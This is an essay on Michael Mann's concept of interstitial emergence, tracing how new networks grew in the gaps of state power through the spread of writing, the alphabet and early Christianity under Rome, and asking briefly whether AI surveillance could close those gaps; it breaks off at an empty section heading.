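# Interstitial emergence: how new networks grow in the gaps of concentrated power, and whether AI could close those gaps

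## What interstitial emergence means

Interstitial emergence is the growth of new networks of people in the spaces that a society's established organizations do not control. The sociologist Michael Mann introduced the term in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Examples include networks of traders who deal across the borders of empires, members of a banned sect, and dissidents who share forbidden typescripts. Many of these networks stay small or vanish, but some have grown strong enough to remake the society around them.

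Past rulers who wanted to stop rival networks from forming had to watch and command people through other people, who were expensive, slow and sometimes disloyal. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make rulers less dependent on such people. Software can read more messages than any police force could, act as an intermediary between people who would once have dealt with each other directly, and do work for which rulers used to need willing subjects. Whether this would be enough to stop new networks depends on what lets them grow.

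### Many networks instead of one society

Mann writes that people are "social, not societal". They need dealings with other people, but those dealings need not all fall within one society, so he rejects the ordinary idea of a society as a bounded whole with the economy, the church and the army as its parts. A farmer may marry within the valley, sell grain in a town two days away, share a religion with strangers a thousand miles off and owe military service to a lord who has never visited. Each tie belongs to a network with its own members and boundaries, and these boundaries rarely coincide. In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) gave this as his reason for dropping "society" as a basic concept.

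Mann discards the concept of society and names four sources of power in its place. Tooze observes in *Empires at War* that a theorist who discards society may be tempted to replace it with a single master source. In this tradition, power is both the capacity to get people to do what they otherwise would not and the capacity of people acting together to get something done. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, Domhoff (2012) calls the first distributive power and the second collective power, and argues that collective power came earlier in human history. A power network is a set of people whose organization or regular dealings give them either capacity.

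The four sources are ideological, economic, military and political, and each depends on its own kind of organization. Ideological power belongs to organizations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, most obviously churches. Economic power comes from organizing how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which only states do. Mann first defined military power as concentrated coercion. In the preface to the 2012 edition he changed this to "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence", to exclude non-military coercion such as a boss threatening to dismiss a worker.

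Sociologists usually treat military power as part of the state, and the historian Perry Anderson and the sociologist Gianfranco Poggi have criticized Mann for separating the two. Anderson objects that a state has no distinctive power of its own, only a mixture of force and belief. Mann replies that one could say the same of landlords and capitalists, and that many armed forces have not been under state control, including feudal levies, the private army of the British East India Company and most guerrillas. The separation seems worth keeping for the study of regimes, if only because a party that runs every ministry can still face a coup by its generals.

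One kind of power can also turn into another. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, compares power with energy in physics, which takes several forms and can't be reduced to any one of them. People who start out trading or praying together may therefore end up with soldiers or seats in government, but they need an organization to get there. Ralph Schroeder stresses this in the introduction to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), a volume of essays on Mann's work, where he reads Mann as arguing that an idea has effects only as far as some network carries it. Mann therefore thinks the French Revolution's message spread less far than one might expect, because few networks abroad could carry it and France's defeat in 1815 limited it further.

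### Why people outrun their institutions

Mann accepts that institutionalization, the settling of power relations into fixed rules and organizations, pulls the separate networks together. Farming for a market, for example, requires some agreement on who owns the land, a court to settle disputes, and protection from raiders. Each network therefore needs the others, and as the rules connecting them become more fixed, they come closer to forming a single society, though people never strictly needed one. If this process were completed, no space of activity would remain outside the effective control of some established organization. Mann calls a space outside that control an interstice, or gap.

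Mann argues that the process is never complete because people care more about their goals than about the rules. They build and extend whatever networks get them what they want, and the rules lag behind. Some challenge existing institutions openly. Others don't intend to, but they make new connections between the old organizations or around their edges, and the consequences for those organizations appear only later. The division of labour adds to this, because people who fight, worship, trade or judge for a living have some control over their own means of power and keep developing them without waiting for everyone else. Mann describes people "tunneling ahead" beneath the visible institutions until a rival arrangement comes into view.

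Mann took much of this from older writers. Karl Marx described commerce as dissolving older orders, and he held that the forces of production keep outgrowing the class relations around them, which creates new classes. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca extended the idea beyond economics, arguing that a new source of wealth, a new religion or a rise in the practical value of knowledge could each dislocate a ruling class. He saw history as a long conflict between rulers, who try to monopolize power and pass it to their children, and new forces pushing their way in.

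Mann differed from Marx and Mosca on where newcomers rise. They wrote as though it happened inside one existing society. Mann points out that Marx's own description of the rise of the bourgeoisie doesn't fit this, because Marx placed it in the "pores" of feudal society. Townspeople linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, began treating their resources as commodities, and so created new networks. One was roughly the size of a state, and another stretched much further, across what the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein named the world system. Mann concludes that the bourgeois revolution created new societies and did not simply change the character of an old one.

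Mann later qualified the argument. In 2012, he wrote that major change comes from several causal chains meeting, some of them new and interstitial, others running through old institutions that are slowly changing. Steam power is one of his examples. Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from the early eighteenth century, James Watt began tinkering with it in 1763, and hundreds of designers made piecemeal improvements over about 150 years. Little of this looks like a new network suddenly emerging from a gap. So finding a new network and a great transformation in the same place is not enough to show that the network caused the transformation.

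### How far a ruler's orders carry

Gaps exist partly because rulers cannot reach everywhere. Political scientists still use Mann's distinction between despotic power, which is what rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, and infrastructural power, which is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Schroeder describes these as power "over" society and power "through" it. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's queen, who can have anyone's head off "provided the person is at hand" but has trouble getting at people once they are out of her sight. Leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot have an opponent killed, but their officials can tax everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

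The two vary independently, so Mann crosses them to get four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: the capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Akkad, Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately |

Real states only approximate these types. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He also thought that infrastructural power has grown through history, with a large jump after industrialization, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no general direction.

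Rulers of the imperial type claimed nearly everything, and in principle the Chinese emperor owned the whole of China, but they had limited means of enforcing such claims. Mann estimates that before Alexander the Great, a Near Eastern army could march only about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles, and the limit stayed there until the eighteenth century. An emperor could send an expedition to punish a distant province, with some difficulty and after bargaining with local allies over food. But even the despots who claimed the most power left the daily government of the province to local notables.

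A regime is fused when one organization controls all or nearly all of the four sources of power. Mann gives examples of partial fusion. Economic and political power were fused in the Soviet state, as were political and military power under the Nazis, Stalinists, Maoists and Catholic inquisitors who killed people merely for belonging to an "enemy" category. Fusion describes who holds the sources, not how far the holder's orders reach. A king who is also high priest, chief landowner and commander of the only army heads a fused regime, but it is still full of gaps if his officials rarely go more than three days' ride from the palace.

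Interstitial emergence is hardest under a fused regime with high infrastructural power. In Mann's authoritarian type, all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command, so rival groups fight for control of the state instead of building power outside it. In 1984, Mann asked whether this had enabled the Soviet Union to keep whatever powers it acquired, and said he did not know.

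### Outflanking

Rulers are always few, and Mann argues that the many put up with them because rulers outflank them by organizing over a wider area or in a way that their opponents cannot match. *Outflankers Or Outflanked?*, which covers the idea's later use in business research, traces the phrase "organizational outflanking" to Mann's 1986 book.

Suppose a hundred villages hate the same tax. Together they could beat the king's soldiers, but each village knows only its neighbours, and the king can send his whole force to one village at a time. Mann argues that states, because they are centralized, can concentrate their resources against any one group even when they are weaker overall. Domhoff applies this to class conflict, which he thinks has been important only in some periods of Western history, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era. At other times only the owners were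 organized, and the result was exploitation with an occasional revolt.

Mann mostly uses "outflanking" for what rulers do to unorganized masses, but the same logic applies to new networks that outflank rulers. A state's authority stops at its frontier, while merchants or believers can organize on both sides of it. Mann observes that ideologies spread "interstitially" inside a state's territory, through contact within a class, a generation or a town, and often cross its borders. A ruler may have far more soldiers than such a movement has members and still not know where to send them.

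Rulers did not always have the advantage. Domhoff draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who compared hundreds of ethnographies and found that members of small foraging societies usually kept would-be bosses in check through gossip, criticism, shunning and, as a last resort, killing. In a band where everyone knows everyone, the rank and file can coordinate as easily as a leader. Rulers gained the advantage with large, permanent organizations. This suggests that the balance of power depends on who can coordinate over the distances that matter at the time, and better communications may help either side.

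### Arising, growing and overturning

Three claims about interstitial emergence are easily confused: that new networks arise, that they survive and grow, and that they dissolve or remake the regime. Mann's most quoted sentence on the subject is that societies "have never been sufficiently institutionalized to prevent interstitial emergence." If true, it establishes only the first claim. It would hold even in a regime where a thousand illegal discussion circles formed every year and the police broke up each one within a month.

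In 1986 Mann wrote that societies *have never been* institutionalized enough, which is a generalization about the past. By 2012 he was writing that power organizations "can never be entirely institutionalized", which is a claim about every possible regime, including ones with tools that nobody had yet built. The historical record can support the earlier claim but can't establish the later one by itself, because a new technology of control might make the later one false.

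For a regime that wants to last, the growth of networks matters more than their emergence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a thousand independent networks form each decade and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of growing large enough to threaten the rulers. The chance that at least one does so within a decade is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If better policing cuts each network's chance to one in 10,000, the risk per decade falls to about 10%, even though just as many networks form. Over a hundred years, the risk at this lower rate is again about 63%. Under these assumptions, a tenfold improvement in control delays the threat roughly tenfold but does not remove it. Real networks are not independent, because a crackdown on one can frighten off others and the success of one can inspire them.

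On a stronger reading of Mann, interstitial emergence sooner or later breaks down any regime that concentrates power. That would require new networks to grow and overturn regimes again and again, which Mann's general argument does not establish. His method also biases the evidence toward the stronger reading. To keep the project manageable, he followed what he called the "leading edge of power", the most advanced civilizations of each period. Such a sample will include many places where something new had recently broken through and few where rulers had suppressed anything new for centuries. Judging how much of the stronger reading holds requires looking at particular cases, including networks that failed.

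### The charge that the concept does not predict

In *Coherence of Social Processes in Topics of Social Order and Disorder*, Persidskaya (2021) writes that interstitial emergence is hard to predict or plan because it happens where several networks of power intersect, and that Mann's stress on chance and unintended results limits what his approach can forecast. She still finds the approach useful for identifying the factors and directions of social change. A critic could go further and object that interstitial emergence is merely a name given to a network after it has succeeded.

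Mann would concede much of this. Some social scientists have told him to test hypotheses drawn from general theories, and he answers that the only propositions true of all societies are "utter banalities". He offers "more of a model than a hard theory", with generalizations that hold for some times and places. That is a fair defence of a historian's method, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a particular regime, with particular tools, could keep its rivals from growing.

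Four questions, asked in the same form of every case, go some way towards meeting the complaint:

1. What gap was there? Distance, ignorance, the cost of enforcement and the ruler's own need for an activity all leave it uncontrolled, and a new technology might remove one of these causes while the others remain.
2. How did the network grow? It needs a way to recruit, to pay its costs and to keep members in touch, and the authorities can attack each of these separately.
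3. What leverage did it gain? Leverage is anything a network can withhold or use that the regime needs or fears, such as labour, money, belief or force.
4. Did the regime suppress the network, absorb it or copy it? Absorption means taking the network into the regime's own organization instead of destroying it. Copying means that the rulers adopt its methods and leave its people outside. They may well do different things to different parts of the same network.

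The answers do not show where the next network will appear, so Persidskaya's point about prediction holds to that extent. Once a network exists, they allow a conditional forecast, provided that the evidence on gap, growth and leverage comes from before the outcome. Otherwise an analyst can easily reason in a circle, deciding that a movement had leverage because it won and then explaining the victory by the leverage. Asking what its members could have withheld, and from whom, on the day before the confrontation makes this mistake less likely. For example, rulers who live off customs duties should be slower to destroy merchants than to destroy a sect that pays them nothing. If they destroy both just as readily, leverage explains much less than it seems to.

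## How traders took up the writing of ancient empires

Rulers usually have better tools than the people they rule, such as faster messengers and fuller tax records. Mann argues that they seldom keep such tools to themselves for long, using writing as his example. Temple scribes in Mesopotamia first wrote to keep accounts. More than two thousand years later, trading peoples were using a much simpler script and managing without a despotic state.

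### From temple stores to trading peoples

Mann lists four techniques that helped states reach further into society: a centrally coordinated division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and messages. Literacy let a ruler's agents carry an order across his territory without changing its wording, and let officials record laws. Merchants can use all four techniques too, since none of them requires a state.

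In Mann's account, scribes at the temple storehouses of the early city-states used picture-signs and word-signs to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. These records made property more secure, but they also tied the people of the surrounding territory more closely to the temple. Scribes later simplified the signs into cuneiform, wedge-shaped marks that stood largely for syllables. Mann holds that only the bureaucracy used this script, and that the script supported the Akkadian empire and its successors in the third and second millennia BC.

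By the time alphabetic writing and parchment became common, around 1000 BC, states had lost their lead to peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Mann thinks their power rivalled that of the despotic empires from then on.

The first part of this story has some statistical support. Leon-Ablan (2024) compared 32 Mesopotamian polities between 3500 and 2900 BC. Those that developed writing built more and larger government buildings and more often had multi-level bureaucracies. Causation may run both ways, since a growing government has more to write down, but nothing in this comparison suggests that writing weakened the early rulers.

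### Why rulers lost control of their tools

Mann's explanation of how writing spread to traders begins with distance. An army could march only 60 to 75 miles without support. A 75-mile radius around a single base covers about 17,700 square miles, slightly more than modern Denmark, and the large empires were many times that size.

Soldiers could control everyday behaviour only near their bases and along the main routes. They could threaten punishment much further away, which was enough to make a distant province pay tribute, perform rituals of submission and refrain from revolt. Day-to-day government still depended on local notables. Yoffee's *Political Economy in Early Mesopotamian States* reviews research that supports this view, with local systems of authority existing alongside central governments and often resisting them.

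A king could send out his own officials instead, but then he had to keep control of them. Mann writes that such agents continually "disappear" into the society around them and take the state's resources with them. Suppose a king gives a lieutenant land in a conquered valley and a scribe to keep the tax accounts. The lieutenant marries a local woman and leaves the land to his son, and the scribe teaches the boy to write. Two generations later, the valley has a literate landowning family that owes the king little. Mann thinks booty, land grants, the profits of office, taxes, coinage and literacy all went through this cycle, belonging first to the state and then to private individuals, and he uses "private" partly in the sense of hidden.

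Successful regimes had more to lose in this way. Mann argues that conquering states could raise output by forcing people to work harder, at least where labour was concentrated, as in mines, plantations and irrigation works. This gave propertied groups a reason to support the state, but they also grew richer under it, and some could eventually do without it. The break-up of such a state sometimes led to a general collapse, but in other cases private groups kept using what the state had built. Mann concludes that large concentrations of private property normally came partly from the break-up of successful despotic states, not from private enterprise alone.

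Rulers lose control of literacy differently from land, though. A king who grants away an estate no longer has it, and he can count what remains. If his scribe teaches a neighbour's children to write, the king keeps the scribe but loses his monopoly on writing, perhaps without noticing, and he can't get it back by dismissing the scribe. One careless official is enough to release a skill that people can easily pass on, and the same is true of an AI model that anyone can download.

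### Merchants who wrote before the alphabet

Cuneiform seems to have spread beyond the bureaucracy earlier than Mann thought. Early in the second millennium BC, merchants from Assur, in what is now northern Iraq, ran trading posts in central Anatolia. Archaeologists have excavated some 23,000 cuneiform tablets at Kaneš, the main post. *Informal Education Tailored to the Needs of Trade* (2025), from CSMC, a manuscript research centre at the University of Hamburg, describes how the merchant families taught their children to write. A few children in Assur may have had outside teachers, but most learned at home from a parent or another relative. Many women, as well as men, could write.

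About 20 of their practice tablets are known. In one common exercise, the pupil converts a weight of gold or tin into silver at a given rate. Other tablets list personal names, or weights from one shekel (8 grams) to 100 talents (3 tons), and one teaches stock phrases for letters. Merchants in different countries had to deal with each other by post, and letters make up nearly 40% of the tablets from Kaneš.

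They also simplified the script by using only a limited set of its signs. Some of their tablets were lopsided and had many grammatical errors, but they were good enough for business. CSMC's *Reading and writing, a matter for men... and women in Mesopotamia* (2022) describes this kind of home teaching as enough for accounts, memoranda and correspondence.

So traders were using the state's technique some 800 or 900 years before Mann says they took it over. This is good evidence that techniques spread beyond the institutions that first use them, since a skill that began in temple storehouses had reached ordinary merchant households. But it makes the alphabet less important than Mann supposed, because people with a practical use for writing had already reduced a difficult script to what they needed. The merchants of Kaneš used writing to sell tin and textiles, and there is no sign that they used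 it to bring down an empire.

### A script from a mining camp

The alphabet fits the leak argument less well. *The ‘He’ Tribe from Serabit el Khadim* (Morenz, 2024) places its invention around 1900 BC in the mountains of south-west Sinai. Egyptian expeditions went there for turquoise and copper, and over the centuries they built a temple to the goddess Hathor, the largest Egyptian temple outside the Nile Valley. The Egyptians worked with Canaanites, who spoke a Semitic language. Some were local Bedouins and others came from further north.

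The Canaanites took pictures from Egyptian hieroglyphs and used each one to write only the first sound of the pictured thing's name in their own language. A drawing of a house, *bet*, stood for *b*. They could now write with fewer than thirty signs, while hieroglyphic writing needed several hundred.

Scholars disagree about who invented the alphabet. Goldwasser argues in *The Miners Who Invented the Alphabet* (2012) that the inventors were miners who could not read Egyptian. About 30 early inscriptions come from the area, mostly from around the mines and the roads to them. They contain mistakes that a trained scribe would be unlikely to make. The signs often face the wrong way by Egyptian rules, and the text on a statue of a "chief miner" runs up and down in circles. The writers also used both the cobra and the viper hieroglyphs, which have different readings in Egyptian, for the letter *n*,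 from the Semitic word for snake.

Christopher Rollston, whose reply Goldwasser quotes, thinks it unlikely that illiterate miners could have invented the alphabet. Writing was an elite activity in antiquity, and he argues that the inventors were probably Semitic-speaking officials in the Egyptian administration, who could have merged the two snakes on purpose. Pierre Tallet, a French Egyptologist interviewed by Smithsonian Magazine, agrees with Goldwasser. In WGBH's *There's an intriguing theory that illiterate miners invented the alphabet* (2016), Aaron Demsky proposes that Canaanite turquoise traders learned the alphabet somewhere else and then left the inscriptions.

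If Rollston is right, the alphabet is a clear case of Mann's leak, because officials learned the state's script in its service and then used that knowledge to write their own language. If Goldwasser is right, the alphabet came from miners rather than officials. They saw writing on the monuments around them and borrowed some of the pictures and the idea that marks can record speech. The mistakes are strong evidence that trained scribes didn't write these inscriptions, but weaker evidence about who invented the system, since someone better educated could have devised it and taught it to people who knew no Egyptian.

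Either way, the setting looks like one of Mann's gaps. One of the mines at Serabit has several Canaanite inscriptions and no Egyptian ones, so Morenz infers that Canaanites probably worked there alone. They identified their own gods with Egyptian ones, and the Egyptians apparently took no notice. Morenz sees them as people who cooperated with the expeditions for their own purposes, not merely as slaves or uneducated workers. The Egyptians needed that cooperation. Their monuments from this period show Canaanite leaders riding donkeys, a mark of high status, whereas older ones had shown enemies being beaten.

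*Goldwasser's Second Rebuttal* argues that being on the edge of a culture can be an advantage to an inventor. That seems plausible here, because a scribe who has spent years mastering hundreds of signs has little reason to look for a system that a miner could learn.

### Eight centuries without a state

The first users of the alphabet do not seem to have been traders keeping accounts. Morenz finds only sacred and commemorative uses, and describes the writers as closer to priests or poets than to merchants. According to Goldwasser, no state or institution used the script for administration until the Iron Age, which began around 1200 BC, and before then people on the margins used it to write their names, the names of gods and short prayers. Her critics reply that officials would have kept duty rosters and payrolls on papyrus. This can't be ruled out, but it relies on documents that have not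 survived.

*Early alphabetic writing in the ancient Near East* (Höflmayer, Misgav and colleagues, 2021) adds evidence on how the script spread. It describes a fragment of a Cypriot milk bowl from Lachish, in modern Israel, with a few letters in ink. One line may contain the word for "slave", perhaps as part of a name. Radiocarbon dates on barley grains from a burnt layer touching the fragment put it in the middle of the fifteenth century BC, making it the oldest securely dated alphabetic inscription from the southern Levant.

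Höflmayer and colleagues argue that the alphabet reached this region through ordinary contact between Egypt and the Levant, well before the height of Egyptian domination in the thirteenth and twelfth centuries. The Lachish fragment is too old to fit the historian Nadav Na'aman's earlier proposal, which linked the alphabet's spread there to scribes at Egyptian centres, no earlier than the fourteenth century.

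The authorities in Canaan meanwhile wrote in other scripts. According to Bible History Daily, local rulers used cuneiform for diplomacy, and Egyptian scribes posted there used hieratic, a cursive Egyptian script. The main exception was Ugarit, a city on the Syrian coast whose scribes made an alphabet out of cuneiform signs.

An easy script was therefore available for eight or nine centuries before the trading peoples became prominent, and it changed very little for most of that time. Mann argues that the alphabet helped end the dominance of states, but the dates fit the reverse order at least as well, with states retreating before the alphabet became a tool of power. Egypt lost its hold on Canaan in the twelfth century, and the Phoenicians, whose letters the Greeks later adapted, then had room to trade and an easy script. On this evidence, the alphabet weakens the leak argument and strengthens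 the argument from gaps. The alphabet developed at the edge of a state's activity and survived for centuries among people whom no scribal institution supervised, becoming a tool of power only after the surrounding states had retreated.

Thorpe (2026), in *Is this the world's oldest alphabet?*, reports on inscribed clay cylinders about 4,400 years old from a tomb at Umm el-Marra, Syria. Scientific American's *World's Oldest Alphabet Found on an Ancient Clay Gift Tag* describes them as possible labels for goods, in a tomb that probably belonged to a wealthy and powerful family. The writing belongs to neither the cuneiform nor the hieroglyphic tradition. Bible History Daily notes a suggestion that the cylinders entered the tomb later, but the excavators firmly reject it. If the writing is alphabetic, the idea of the alphabet is some 500 years older than the Sinai inscriptions and owed even less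 to state scribes. Its first known users would also have been rich, which would undermine the view that the alphabet was invented at the margins.

### How Assyria took over the alphabet

Mann concludes from the history of such techniques that almost none of them belongs inherently to the state or to the society outside it. Statistics, for example, began as facts for states to use and became a tool of large corporations. He also concludes that the lead in developing these techniques alternates between the two, because those that private groups develop create new opportunities for central control. His modern example is the Soviet Union, whose systems of communication, surveillance and accounting resembled those that capitalist firms had pioneered in the West. He doesn't trace who copied what, and resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing.

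Assyria is a better documented case. By the ninth century BC it was an empire conquering the Aramaic-speaking states to its west. Radner (2021), in *Diglossia and the Neo-Assyrian Empire’s Akkadian and Aramaic Text Production*, shows that Assyria took scribes from these states into its administration, much as it took defeated soldiers into its armies. Palace reliefs show the scribes working in pairs after a battle to record the same booty or tribute. One writes cuneiform on a tablet or waxed board while the other writes Aramaic on a leather scroll.

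Radner interprets this as a security measure. Two people who recorded the same goods separately, in different scripts, one of which came from Assyria's rivals, would find it harder to tamper with the figures or collude, so the court could place more trust in distant agents. In Mann's account, these were the agents who kept disappearing with the state's property.

About 200 Aramaic legal documents survive from the Assyrian empire, compared with around 2,000 in Assyrian cuneiform. Aramaic's true share was probably higher, because records on leather rotted while clay tablets lasted. The Babylonian empire that followed stopped keeping double records, and large parts of its bureaucracy worked entirely in alphabetic Aramaic.

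Mann's claim that literacy went on to undermine despotism is too strong. The Aramean scribes had a skill that the Assyrian court wanted, which got them posts in the administration but did not save the states they had served.

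## Christianity under Rome and under the Tokugawa shoguns

The Assyrian court could hire the Aramean scribes because it wanted only their skill. A new religion is harder for rulers to employ, since its members answer to an authority the rulers did not appoint. Christianity spread as a new religion under two strong states, with opposite results. In the Roman Empire it grew from a few followers of an executed preacher into a religion that an emperor adopted in 312. In Japan it gained perhaps 300,000 followers within 65 years of the first missionary's arrival. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868, then reduced it to scattered, secret communities, mostly of farmers and fishermen.

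### A faith that crossed class and region

Mann distinguishes two kinds of ideological power in *Ideology transcendent*, the chapter on Christianity in his 1986 book. Immanent morale strengthens an existing group. Rome's ruling class had it because its members shared an education and way of life, so a landowner from Gaul and one from Syria could recognize each other as the same sort of person. Transcendent ideology cuts across existing groups and joins people who would otherwise have little to do with each other. Christianity was a transcendent ideology, and Mann calls the community it created the Christian ecumene. The religion spread through all the major classes of the empire, mostly by diffusion rather than command.

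The gap was ordinary life in the towns. Roman officials and the local notables who worked with them collected taxes, put down riots and staged public sacrifices. They did not decide where a travelling leatherworker lodged, whom he worked beside, or who came to supper in a private house. Mann traces Christianity's spread along trade routes and through such towns and households. Congregations met in members' homes, where relatives, slaves, freed slaves and business contacts already mixed, so one household could carry the faith from one class to another.

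Other cults, including those of Isis and Cybele, travelled the same routes. Mann says that Christianity answered real social needs. That is probably true, but it could be said of any religion that succeeded. Schroeder observes that critics attack Mann's treatment of ideological power more than any other part of his model. In this case, the account is better at explaining how Christianity could spread than why people wanted it.

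### Stark's arithmetic

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarizes the sociologist Rodney Stark's proposal, in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), that Christianity grew exponentially at a steady rate. Many scholars used to assume that it grew through mass conversions, partly because the Book of Acts describes some and partly because they could not see how else so few people could become so many. Stark, who had earlier studied the growth of the Mormons, started with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and assumed growth of 40% a decade, so the number in year *t* is 1,000 × 1.4^((*t* − 40)/10). Liberal Pastor's *The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes his results as 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6,299,832 in 300.

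This works out at 3.42% a year. Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* notes that a congregation of 100 would need to gain only three or four people a year to match that rate. Peter Turchin's blog compares conversion through personal contact to a chemical reaction whose product speeds up the reaction, since each convert gives outsiders one more Christian to meet. A sect whose members know only each other soon runs out of people to convert, and Stark thought Christianity kept growing because its members kept up friendships outside the church.

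The evidence for the starting number is very weak. Stark's 1,000 was a guess, and the historian Keith Hopkins found no reliable statistics in the ancient sources, according to Bart Ehrman in The Ehrman Blog's *The Rate of Christian Growth*. The New Testament suggests that the movement began with about 20 people. The Ehrman Blog's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* calculates that it would have had to grow by 56% a decade from that start to reach 6 million by 312.

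How much this matters depends on whether the rate or the total is held fixed. If the rate stays at 40% a decade and the starting number falls from 1,000 to 500, the total for the year 300 also halves, to about 3.15 million. But if the total stays at 6.3 million, a start of 500 raises the rate only to about 44%, because the difference is spread over 26 decades. The rate is therefore fairly secure if the total is. But the total is also an estimate, roughly a tenth of an empire of 60 million people, and Stark chose a rate that would produce it, so his 6.3 million is not evidence of how many Christians there were. His calculation shows that unremarkable growth could have produced such a number without mass conversions, though it doesn't rule them out.

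Specialists in early Christianity disliked Stark's book, and Ehrman, in another post on The Ehrman Blog, mentions their complaints that it used ancient sources uncritically. Stark's arithmetic was better received. Hopkins accepted it for his own article after checking that it was plausible. Sim (2005), in *How many Jews became Christians in the first century?*, thinks that Stark's totals are probably about right but that growth was less smooth. Several years after making his estimates, Stark learned of Roger Bagnall's reconstruction of Christian growth in Egypt, which rises along a similar curve. This separate evidence supports Stark's estimates, though it comes from a single province.

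The historian Ramsay MacMullen used the floor space of known churches and got a much lower figure, about 1%. WORLD's *Christians in the Roman countryside* questions both numbers, and partly blames the old assumption that nearly all early Christians lived in towns. If that were true, and 10 million of the empire's 60 million people were townspeople, Stark's 6.3 million Christians would have made up most of the urban population by 300, which is hard to believe. Either there were fewer Christians or many of them lived in the country.

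Hopkins was most interested in how few Christians there were for so long. On Stark's figures, one person in 8,000 was a Christian in the year 100. A typical congregation had between a dozen and 200 members, and Sim argues that the movement never had more than 1,000 Jewish members during the first century. A governor could spend his whole career without meeting a Christian. Small numbers protected the movement from attention, but they also meant that one fire or bad quarrel could end Christianity in a town.

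### Cheap travel and large cities

Fousek, Kaše and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial constraints on the diffusion of religious innovations*, tested whether transport and city size alone could explain where and when Christianity appeared. They took travel costs from ORBIS, a Stanford model of Roman roads, rivers and sea routes that links 648 cities, and added estimates of city populations. They took data on the spread of Christianity from a 1958 atlas that maps 54 congregations by the year 100, 111 by 200 and 594 by 304.

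Nobody has records of how many people travelled between Roman cities, so the researchers estimated it with a gravity model, in which contact between two cities is proportional to √(N₁N₂)/d², where N₁ and N₂ are their populations and d is the cost of travel. Two large ports with a cheap sea passage between them therefore have far more contact than two hill towns that are closer on a map.

They then converted contact into effective distance, a measure from network science. If a share *p* of the traffic leaving one city goes to another, the effective distance between them is 1 − log *p*. With natural logarithms, a city that receives half of the traffic is at a distance of 1.7, and one that receives a hundredth is at 5.6. For cities without a direct link, the distance is the smallest total along any chain of links between them. This method gives the likely path and order of spread without simulating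 travellers and converts step by step.

Among 135 cities, those at a greater effective distance from Jerusalem tended to get their first known congregation later, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The model correctly predicts an early congregation in Rome, which was far from Jerusalem but large and well connected, and early clusters in smaller towns around such centres. It fits the first two centuries well but does not separate cities that gained a congregation in the second century from those that did so in the third, when the number of recorded congregations rose steeply. It also predicts many early congregations in Egypt and around Carthage that do not appear in the atlas.

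A correlation of 0.43 is moderate, and the data may inflate it. Historians know about early congregations mostly from Christian writers, who were more likely to mention large, well-connected cities whether or not Christianity reached them first. Fousek and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are biased but think them good enough to show broad patterns. The atlas must also miss a great deal, judging by Stark's figures.

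| Year | Christians in Stark's model | Share of 60 million | Congregations in the atlas | Christians per congregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,530 | 0.01% | 54 | 139 |
| 200 | 217,795 | 0.4% | 111 | 1,962 |
| 300 | 6,299,832 | 10.5% | 594 (by 304) | 10,606 |

Only the first average is believable for groups that met in houses. Most cities probably had several congregations by then, and many places that had one left no record. Stark's totals may also be too high. Fousek and colleagues prefer an estimate of 2.5 to 3.5 million Christians in the year 300, which implies growth of about 34% a decade from between 7,000 and 10,000 in the year 100.

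The study still supports Mann on one point. Rome built its roads and kept the sea lanes open for soldiers, grain and officials, and a small sect could use the same routes to reach every large city in the empire. Rome could not easily have closed these routes to Christians without closing them to everyone.

### Why Roman persecution failed

Kinzig's *Christian Persecution in Antiquity* (2021) shows that the danger to Christians was irregular. They were attacked in the city of Rome under Nero and Domitian, then faced local police actions from 111 to 249, a decade of persecution between 249 and 260, and the "Great Persecution" that Diocletian began in 303.

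For most of this time, the authorities did not search for Christians. Around 112, Pliny the Younger, who governed a province in what is now northern Turkey, asked the emperor Trajan what to do with people accused of being Christians. Trajan told him to punish those who were proved guilty and refused to recant, but not to hunt for Christians or accept anonymous accusations. Enforcement therefore depended on whether neighbours made accusations and governors took the time to pursue them, so a Christian could be executed in one city while a congregation in the next met undisturbed.

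In 249–250 the emperor Decius made a more thorough attempt, ordering the inhabitants of the empire to sacrifice to the gods. Local commissions issued a signed certificate to each person who did, and more than 40 of these certificates survive on papyrus from Egypt. Many Christians sacrificed, others bribed officials for a certificate, and some died for refusing. But the certificate recorded only what someone had done on one day. No official came back the next year to check, and Decius died in battle in 251. Many of those who had given in then asked their bishops to take them back.

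Valerian attacked the clergy from 257 until the Persians captured him in 260, and his son Gallienus ended the persecution. Digeser (2023), in *The Effect of Persecution on Religious Communities*, accepts recent arguments that Gallienus gave Christians full legal status. By the time Diocletian ordered officials to destroy churches and burn scriptures, some Christians in Carthage and Alexandria had close ties to the imperial court. Constantius, Diocletian's colleague in the far west, did little to enforce the orders beyond pulling down buildings. Galerius, one of the keenest persecutors, called off the campaign in 311.

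So Rome had the will to suppress Christianity only for a few years at a time, under emperors who did not rule for long, and it had to rely on officials whose enthusiasm varied. It also had no list of Christians, so each new campaign began by asking the whole population, or whoever was within reach, to prove its loyalty again.

### Constantine's bargain

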